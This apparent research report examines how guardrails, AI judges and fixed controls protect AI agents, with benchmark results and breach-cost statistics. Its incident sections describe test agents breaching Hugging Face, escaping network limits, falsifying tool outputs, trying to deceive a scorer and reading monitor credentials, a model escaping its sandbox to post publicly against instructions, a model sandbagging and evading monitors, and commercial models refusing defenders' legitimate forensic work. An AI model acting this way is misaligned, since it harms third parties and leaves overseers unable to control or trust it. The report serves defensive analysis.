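The team concluded that prompts and AI judges close none of these gaps. Its list of recommended controls starts with access control, followed by sandboxing, outbound limits and keeping secrets away from the agent, and ends with using a recent model, particularly as a judge. Where agents had strict outbound limits, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

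NVIDIA draws this conclusion from its experts' experience and doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred. It also makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. But the SANS and AWS specialists reached a similar conclusion, writing that "the model is never the control". They also warn against the sales assistant's combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

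The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects prompt injection to remain a problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its instructions and data separately. They can't do this with a language model, which only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with privileges that an outsider may always be able to misuse.

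He advises putting more effort into safeguards outside the model than into keeping malicious text away from it. He endorses the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. When the sales assistant reads a stranger's email, for example, it shouldn't have access to anything the stranger couldn't see. He accepts that some products can reduce the risk of prompt injection, but warns buyers about any that claim to "stop" it.

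The NCSC also co-signed the Australian Signals Directorate's cautious 2026 guidance on AI agents, according to CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes NIST's plan for "control overlays", which would tailor its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI systems such as language models and autonomous agents. That catalogue already covers least privilege and limits on network connections.

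None of this advice rules out AI checks. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* reports that Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis recommends sandboxes but also sees value in a "guardian agent" that combines fixed rules with AI to watch other agents.

### Testing the controls around coding agents

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what individual controls achieve in practice in harnesses, the software that runs a coding agent's tool calls and enforces its permissions. It checked 40 harnesses for ten kinds of security mechanism, or 400 combinations in all. It confirmed that 205 were present, but 109 of those were off by default.

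The researchers then ran 2,500 trials in six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. Each of the 23 tasks combined a legitimate request with hostile material in the working environment. Fixed checks recorded how much of the requested work the agent completed and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred. For most mechanisms, they compared results with the mechanism on and off.

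One comparison involved an AI guardrail, a separate model (Qwen3.8-27B) that decided on each permission request when automatic approval was off. With automatic approval on, the harness skipped these requests. In the table, "the mechanism" refers to this AI reviewer.

| Mechanism | Attack effects that occurred, off → on | Work checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer for permission requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
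| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100.0% → 80.0% |
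| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

The researchers tested each mechanism on its own tasks, so the rows don't provide a fair ranking. The AI reviewer prevented a large share of the attack effects, while the injection filter made almost no difference. But the researchers changed one mechanism at a time, so the results don't show how much the reviewer would add to a well-configured sandbox.

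The reviewer's results also varied widely between harnesses. In Qwen Code, the reviewer prevented every attack effect, but the agent passed only 50.0% of work checks, down from 94.6% with automatic approval. In Codex, the agent passed 95.4% of work checks, but 81.7% of attack effects still occurred. The same model reviewed requests in both, so part of the difference probably comes from which actions each harness sends for approval.

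Fixed controls varied just as much. Limits on file locations reduced attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex, but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. A fixed control guarantees only what its rule covers, and two products can use the same name for rules that cover different things. The good result for blocked commands should also be treated with caution, because a block list stops only the commands someone thought to include. In gptme, which has a built-in list that the researchers couldn't turn off, 40.0% of the attack effects still occurred.

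Network isolation is the clearest example of a fixed control blocking legitimate work. It caused 162 additional failures in the work checks, 161 of them on steps that needed the network. The agents' local coding work was almost unaffected. In one task, installing legitimate software required the same kind of connection as the attack, so blocking that connection stopped both.

### The cost of a hardened environment

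Davidovich and colleagues measured this drawback more broadly with Boundary-Bench, which runs coding agents under increasingly strict policies. They tested each of 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks, with three attempts per task under each policy. The first policy was open, the second removed administrator rights, and the third also made system folders read-only, tightened privileges further and allowed connections only to a fixed list of domains.

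Under the strictest policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell only 7.1 points, but its costs rose 167.3%. A company that chooses an agent by its score in an open environment could therefore choose the wrong one for its own network.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the strictest policy. Removing administrator rights therefore accounted for about three quarters of the drop, and the much stricter limits on files and connections added only 1.8 percentage points.

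The agents rarely gave up when the environment blocked them. In most of the additional failures, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. The researchers examined 200 restricted runs of two tasks and traced 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent couldn't download it. These workarounds stayed within the rules, but a company might still want a judge to review an agent that has just been blocked.

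A company can predict much of the effect of stricter permissions on an agent's success rate before it runs the agent. Agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution. The sales company could replay last month's database queries and replies with the proposed permissions and count how many would fail.

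Boundary-Bench measures only the drawbacks of restrictions, not how many attacks they stop. All its tasks are coding tasks, so the percentages may not apply to an assistant that mainly reads and sends email.

### Which deletion did the user mean?

Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant to delete the duplicate record for a customer named Patel. Two customers have that name, and one of them has two records. The assistant needs permission to delete records, and that permission also covers the other customer's only record. A fixed rule can't determine which record the salesperson meant, but an AI judge that receives the request and the records might. In tests, AI reviewers have missed between 11% and 81% of dangerous actions, with the worst result on ambiguous requests like this one.

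Fixed rules can cover more than this example suggests. In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, Hong, She and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the clearly specified requirements, usually with simple checks. For example, software can stop an airline's agent from changing a booking after the passenger has flown part of it. On three benchmarks, such rules improved safety and security without making the agents less useful.

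But 85% of the benchmarks had no policy specific enough to enforce and gave only goals such as discretion or common sense. The 74% therefore applies only to requirements that someone had already made precise, mostly for agents with a narrow job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a version of the same paper, acknowledges that some requirements still need a model's judgement.

The usual reply is that a probabilistic check offers no guarantee, and this matters most against an attacker who can keep trying. If a judge misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is

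1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer of them. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a company that logs failed tool calls may catch them early. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on a judge alone to protect its customer database from a stranger's email.

Overeager actions differ from attacks because nobody is searching for the judge's weak point. A judge that stops 83% of overeager actions, as Anthropic's did in its March test, prevents most of the harm, though it can't guarantee that it will stop any particular one. A fixed rule can then limit the harm from the actions it misses. For example, if the company caps the assistant at 20 emails per task and the judge reviews each batch of refund promises once, the assistant can send at most 20 emails in a task where the judge misses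 a bad batch.

| Protection | Average refund promises sent per incident |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Judge alone | 51 |
| Cap alone | 20 |
| Both | 3.4 |

The figures assume that the judge misses 17% of batches whatever their size. The cap helps more than the judge in this example, but adding the judge still removes most of the remaining risk. The cap would also block a legitimate notice to 300 customers until a person approved it.

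### When an AI writes the fixed rules

Writing precise rules takes work, so some systems have a language model write them. Hong and colleagues class these systems as probabilistic even when ordinary software enforces the rules. Suppose the sales company asks a model to turn "customers may receive details of their own orders" into a rule, and the model writes one that checks whether the recipient is a customer but not whether the order is theirs. The software will enforce this rule exactly as written, so one customer can receive details of another's order.

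CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses software to check an agent's plan against such a rule before any tool runs. A language model can translate a plain-English requirement, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, into formal logic. Software rejects rules that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. It then examines every path through the plan and sends violations back to the planning model for repair. Because the software simplifies loops in the plan, it may block some safe plans. The software can prove that a plan follows the rule, but not that the rule expresses what the person meant.

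An AI-written rule can still be more reliable than an AI judge. A person can read the rule once and test it on old cases, but nobody can review every decision a judge makes on 10,000 tool outputs a week. If the model writes the rule before the agent reads any outside text, a hostile email can't influence the rule.

Both advantages disappear if the system rewrites its rules during a task. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* proposes policies that change as the agent's plan changes, with a component that approves each new version. If that component is another language model, it can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the rule. For the sales assistant, a person could approve any change that widens access to customer data, while software accepts changes that only narrow it.

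## What did monitoring catch and miss in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Automated monitoring raised alerts before the most serious AI agent incident of 2026, but people let the agents continue. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's tools had raised alerts 14 days and 6 days before the agents got in. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

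### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so most requests for help probably came from agents with impossible or nearly impossible tasks.

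OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They put much of their effort into deceiving an AI reviewer that they believed would check how they had obtained each answer, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such reviewer.

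The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of OpenAI's usual AI guardrails were off during the test. OpenAI had removed the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests so that the test could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without Auto-review and without the instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial products. OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought mainly covered internal coding agents, not research tests like this one. The remaining safeguards were a sandbox, limits on outbound connections and a conventional cybersecurity monitoring tool. The outbound limits blocked at least one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but agents later got around them.

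### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

OpenAI had three warnings before the breach and one after it.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | The monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
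| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert was accurate, and responders found the message board. OpenAI says the board's importance was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. A better detector would have made no difference if the same people had made the same decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

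The July response was much stronger, but it dealt with weaknesses the agents had already used. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

None of OpenAI's tools detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. This match linked the agents to the attack, so OpenAI's discovery depended partly on Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

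The last alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's internal store.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its chain-of-thought monitors find something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had met both limits on 19 July, the test would have stopped by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

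OpenAI now also requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network limits, and it is building tools to shut down a whole class of tests at once. It stopped all use of the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI wrote afterwards that many research workloads would remain paused until they met the new security standard.

### How Hugging Face found the attack

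Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security alerts, and that a combination of those signals revealed the breach. The company published this account on 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was.

The AI system found an attack that OpenAI's tools had missed, but not in time to prevent the damage. Agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face machine early on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, almost 58 hours later. The disclosure doesn't include the time of the first alert, but Hugging Face later ensured that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

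Delay is dangerous when the attacker is a group of agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days. That averages more than 160 an hour, so an alert left unread overnight could easily give the attacker time for 1,000 more actions.

Guardrails then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The refusals were false alarms, which are usually a small nuisance but here blocked the defenders in an emergency. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation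 should therefore arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

### Would the missing guardrails have stopped it?

OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident. It ran Auto-review on some records of the attack and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. It also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In another test, giving agents the instructions and software used in its coding product cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level.

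These results are plausible, but they come from OpenAI testing its own products on an incident it had already studied. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it improve its searches for this kind of behaviour, and it reports no false-positive rate for the replayed cases. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claims, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not assess how well safeguards worked.

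The number of agents makes an attack harder to block but easier to notice. Suppose a judge stops 90% of attempts at some dangerous step, and 700 agents each try it once. About 70 will succeed, and any of them can post what it learned for the others. But suppose a monitor has only a 1% chance of noticing each agent. If those chances are independent, the probability that it notices at least one of the 700 is

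1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

This makes OpenAI's claim about an early alert easier to believe than any claim that a judge would have blocked the whole attack. It also means the response matters more than the detection rate. The responders on 27 June already had a correct alert, so another might not have changed their decision unless the rules for stopping a test had also changed.

A monitor also needs a trustworthy record of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained tool outputs that agents had falsified. In one transcript, the output shown did not come from the command the agent appeared to run. But OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

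The two accounts conflict, unless OpenAI is referring to a different log. The damage was limited in either case, because all the falsified outputs that investigators found were small tests and the agents' preparations were still visible earlier in the transcript. A monitor that read the whole transcript could have noticed those preparations, but one that checked a single tool call could have accepted a false result. Records that an agent can't alter, such as network logs kept elsewhere, would provide a check on both.

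The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search transcripts that were too long for people to read. It missed some falsified outputs, including those made by the agent that started the message board. The results also depended on the wording of the search. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave figures of around 50%.

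### A model that posted to public GitHub

A second OpenAI case led to a monitor that examines sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on a problem for very long periods, which a limited group of staff was using under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but contributors to the public project it was working on were instructed to post to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a step on which earlier models had given up, and then posted the result to GitHub.

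OpenAI doesn't say whether a person or a monitor noticed first. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the project cited it. The result was harmless, but if the post had contained customer data, deleting it would have come too late.

After this and similar cases, OpenAI paused access to the model. The company's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. The same could happen with the sales assistant. Looking up one customer is routine, but looking up the ten largest in a morning is suspicious if none of them has written in. A judge that examines each lookup separately would probably allow all ten.

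The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has examined it. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. But one of them was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out.

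OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July, the same day it discovered the link to Hugging Face, it reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use. The statement covered staff use of one model, not the cyber tests. Even so, the reliability of such a report depends on how well the monitoring detects evasion.

### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's claim that monitoring would have caught them early depends on such reasoning being visible, and its newest model reveals less of its reasoning.

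OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

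These tests show what Astra can do when told to, not what it does in normal use. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

However, the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and what share of that misbehaviour the monitor detects. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90% of cases, giving 90 flags. If the newer model gets 45 flags but the monitor catches only 60% of its cases, it has misbehaved 75 times. Flags have halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a quarter. These detection rates are invented, and the drop for Astra may be entirely real, but a company can't use flag counts to compare two models unless its monitor works equally well on both.

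OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use when it works for outside customers as well as for OpenAI's own staff, which the company says takes a significant amount of computing power. It also says the results show a need for ways to check a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern among some outside experts about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers of a network repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard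 for keeping reasoning readable.

### An attack on an assistant with its guardrail on

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without most of OpenAI's guardrails, but researchers have also got past a guardrail that was switched on. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that a single email could get past Microsoft's prompt injection detector and make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak internal data without the user clicking on anything.

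The researchers called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and said no customers had been affected. The case resembles the hostile email to the sales assistant and shows that such an attack could work against a major product, but not how often the detector failed against real attackers. Because a detector raises no alert about an attack it misses, Microsoft needed somebody outside the system to find the gap.

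### A guard is also a target

A security tool needs access to the systems it protects, and an attacker who takes over the tool gets that access too. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI monitoring tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them. An attacker with control of such a tool might be able to switch off alerts or feed it false data, and the people relying on it could take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. In its report, OpenAI advises companies to assume that agents will attack security controls.

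Gateways carry a similar risk. A gateway is software that passes requests between a company's applications and its AI models, and many companies run their guardrails there because all the traffic goes through one place. In March 2026, attackers reportedly compromised the software package of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. A gateway may hold the keys to every model the company uses and can read every prompt and answer. An attacker who breaks into it might get data from every assistant, instead of the one customer database they might get by breaking into a sales assistant.

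A company should subtract this added risk from the benefit of the tool:

net benefit per year = losses prevented − chance of compromise × cost of compromise

Suppose a gateway protects 20 assistants and prevents losses of £10,000 a year on each, or £200,000 in total. If a compromise of the gateway would cost £8 million, a 2.5% annual chance of compromise cancels the benefit. The company could reduce the cost of a compromise by giving each assistant its own limited key, deleting stored prompts quickly and keeping logs where neither the agents nor the gateway can change them. Running a guard model on the company's own machines also avoids sending sensitive text to another supplier, which Hugging Face counted as an advantage of using GLM-5.2.

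### Why published incidents overstate failure

Companies seldom report harm that they prevented. A company may have to notify the victims of a leak, but there is no one to notify when an email is blocked. Someone would also have to investigate the blocked action to find out whether it would have done damage. Anthropic's account of three actions that auto mode stopped and OpenAI's figures from its routine monitor are exceptions.

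Datadog, which makes monitoring software, provides another example. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarizes Datadog's own account, describes an AI reviewer that checks about 10,000 proposed code changes a week. When an attacking AI agent submitted malicious changes to the company's public code, the first alert came a few seconds later. A summary of a company's account of its own tool is weak evidence of how well the tool works overall, but the speed contrasts sharply with the delays at OpenAI.

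Guardrails can look less effective than they are if companies publish failures more often than successes. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and guardrails stop 900 of them. If companies publish one in five of the failures and one in 100 of the successes, the public record will contain 20 failures and nine successes. The guardrails would appear to stop 31% of dangerous actions when they actually stop 90%.

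Unnoticed failures create the opposite error, because nobody can publish an incident they don't know about. OpenAI did not learn until August about an incident on 18 June involving access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A count of known incidents made in July would have left it out.

Published incident reports can't provide a detection rate, even if they are all accurate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If companies also logged the actions that guardrails stopped and checked a random sample of those that guardrails allowed, outsiders could begin to estimate how often the guardrails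 work.

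## Do organisations that use these tools suffer fewer or cheaper breaches?

Published incidents can't show how often AI-SPM and guardrails work. Comparing many organisations with and without the tools would be more informative, but no published study appears to do this. The closest evidence comes from IBM's annual study of breach costs and from insurers' studies of older security controls.

### IBM's $670,000 figure

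IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* compares firms by their level of shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without their employer's approval or oversight. A breach cost firms with a lot of shadow AI $4.74 million on average, compared with $4.07 million for firms with little or none.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data in 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Interviewees estimated each kind of cost by choosing a value on a number line. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results. The report acknowledges that the sample was not scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that it probably favoured firms with more mature security programmes.

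Other differences between the two groups could easily explain the $670,000 gap. For example, US firms made up 11% of the sample, and their breaches cost an average of $10.22 million. The other countries' figures imply an average of about $3.7 million outside the US. If US firms made up 16% of the group with a lot of shadow AI and 6% of the other group, that alone would produce a gap of about $650,000. Staffing could have a similar effect. Breaches cost $1.57 million more at firms with a serious shortage of security skills than at other firms, and firms with that shortage may also be worse at controlling which AI tools their staff use.

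Even without these problems, the study couldn't show whether a tool prevents breaches, because every firm in it had been breached. The average cost per breach can also rise when a tool works. Suppose a group of firms would have had eight breaches costing $1 million each and two costing $10 million each, an average of $2.8 million. If a tool prevents six of the $1 million breaches, the average rises to $5.5 million, although total losses fall from $28 million to $22 million.

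IBM also estimated how 30 factors relate to breach costs. AI governance technology was associated with costs that were $191,893 lower, and "gen AI security tools" with costs that were $162,574 lower. These are the study's closest categories to AI-SPM and guardrails, but both are broad, and the second might include tools that use generative AI for ordinary security work. IBM analysed each factor separately, so a firm that bought several tools counts towards the apparent benefit of each one.

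The result for quantum security tools on the same list suggests how misleading this can be. These tools were associated with breach costs $196,951 lower, a slightly larger difference than for AI governance technology. They mainly prepare for future quantum computers that could break today's encryption, so they probably did little to reduce the cost of breaches in 2024. More likely, firms with the money and staff to prepare for a distant threat also handle present ones well.

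### The 2026 edition

The next edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), from a trade site, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), from a law firm, both report that the share of firms with a security incident involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, and that breaches involving it cost an average of $5.39 million.

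None of the three updates the $670,000 comparison. The nearest figure is the $400,000 gap between breaches involving shadow AI and the average for all breaches. The equivalent gap in 2025 was about $200,000. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so the change may partly reflect which firms took part.

The 2026 data show one strong association between a control that posture management checks and AI-related breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of firms with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, while 40% of all the breached firms used such controls. Since 21% of the sample had an AI-related breach, these figures imply that about 32% of firms without the controls had one, compared with about 4% of firms with them.

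This eightfold difference is weaker evidence for restricting access than it looks. The two questions may have used different definitions of access control, and people whose AI system has just been breached are likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper". The figures also cover only access controls, which a company can set up without buying a posture tool.

The same article reports average savings of $1.93 million per breach from AI and automation. The figure concerns firms that use AI in their general security work, such as detecting and containing attacks, so it isn't evidence about guardrails. As ComplexDiscovery points out, the study doesn't control for how mature each firm's security programme is, so the difference is only a correlation.

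### What insurance claims show

Insurers have better outcome data than survey firms, because they know which clients made a claim and can include those that didn't. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* calculates a "signal strength":

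signal strength = chance of an event without the control / chance of an event with the control

A value of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to report an event. Events include notices of possible claims that never led to an insured loss.

| Control | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces standard settings on the firm's systems | 5.58 |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 |
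| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Multifactor authentication for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| Multifactor authentication for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |

The top result is encouraging for posture management, which also compares settings with a standard. But the software in the study restored the correct settings, while a posture tool may only recommend a change. The 5.58 also depends on a small group, the 4% of firms that lacked the control. Since almost every other firm had it, those firms were probably behind in other ways too.

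The bottom result is a clear sign of confounding. If it were causal, requiring multifactor authentication for administrators would make a firm about 18% more likely to have an event. More plausibly, firms that expect attacks are more likely to require it. Marsh McLennan found a better result, 1.44, for firms that used multifactor authentication in all three ways it asked about.

A later report from Marsh, *Cybersecurity signals*, found that firms which regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that response planning ranked fourth of the 12 types of control in reducing breach claims. Rehearsals may stop a small intrusion from becoming a claim, though they can't keep an attacker out. But firms that rehearse are probably also more careful in general,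 which may explain some of the difference.

None of Marsh McLennan's 12 types of control is specific to AI, so neither report tests AI-SPM or guardrails. Insurers have started to look for AI-related losses. Resilience, an insurer whose clients have average revenue of about $2 billion, found no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents in the first half of 2026 (*2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, 2026). Deception of people, such as phishing and fake voices, accounted for 85.3% of losses. S&P Global quotes an industry source who also says that AI has so far affected claims mainly through more convincing phishing and deepfakes.

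This seems to conflict with IBM's 2026 figures, in which a fifth of firms had an AI-related breach and prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million. But the two sources count different things. IBM counts records that were only "potentially put at risk" as breached, and many of its AI-related breaches began with compromised plug-ins or badly configured cloud services, which an insurer might not classify as attacks on AI. The $5.89 million average may also be based on very few cases. In 2025, 17% of the firms with an AI incident reported prompt injection, which is about 13 of the 600 firms studied. If that share was the same in 2026, the average covers about 21 firms.

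The lack of claims isn't evidence that guardrails work, either. Resilience's clients may have few agents with dangerous permissions, or may have had losses that nobody traced to an agent. Resilience expects losses from attacks by AI agents to appear later.

### Confidence, adoption and outcomes

Surveys often measure how confident people are in their security. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes a survey by WanAware, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Nine in ten of the IT leaders surveyed were confident they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure an agent's impact within minutes. Both figures are beliefs, and WanAware could have tested the first by planting a harmless unregistered agent at each company and recording how long the IT team took to find it.

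Adoption figures show what firms have bought or set up. According to ComplexDiscovery, the share of firms using AI governance technology fell from 39% in IBM's 2025 study to 33% in 2026, and the share that regularly audit for unapproved AI, or shadow AI, fell from 34% to 29%. Incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled over the same period. Employees were probably also using much more AI, which could have caused the rise by itself, so these figures don't show that a lack of controls was responsible.

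Alert counts measure what security tools detect, rather than the harm that results. According to a CrowdStrike report cited by IT Brew, detected risky behaviour by agents is growing 2.5 times as fast as risky behaviour by people. CrowdStrike sells security software, and its figure would rise if companies ran more agents or if its detection improved, even if each agent behaved as before. For the sales company, a useful outcome to measure would be the number of customers whose details reached the wrong person, or the cost of honouring mistaken refund promises.

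### Why users of the tools can look better or worse than they are

Well-run firms buy more security tools, which makes the tools look more effective than they are. The tools also uncover incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed, which makes them look less effective. In IBM's 2025 study, 11% of the breached firms didn't know whether they had had an incident involving shadow AI. A firm that buys a discovery tool may change its answer from "unsure" to "yes" without suffering any more harm.

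Suppose two groups of firms would each have 40 incidents a year without a security tool. The first group doesn't use one, notices 40% of its incidents and reports 16. The second group uses a tool that halves its incidents to 20 and detects 90% of them, so it reports 18. The second group reports slightly more incidents even though it had half as many.

Vendors also choose what to publish. Vectra AI's *AI security posture management explained* lists five incidents alongside the AI-SPM control that "would have prevented" each one, but doesn't describe any test of this. For one of them, EchoLeak, it recommends monitoring with prompt-injection detection, but the EchoLeak email got past a prompt-injection detector that Microsoft already had.

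Vectra AI also misquotes IBM. It says breaches involving shadow AI cost $670,000 more than average ($4.63 million against $3.96 million). IBM's average for all breaches was $4.44 million, so the difference was about $200,000.

### A study that could answer the question

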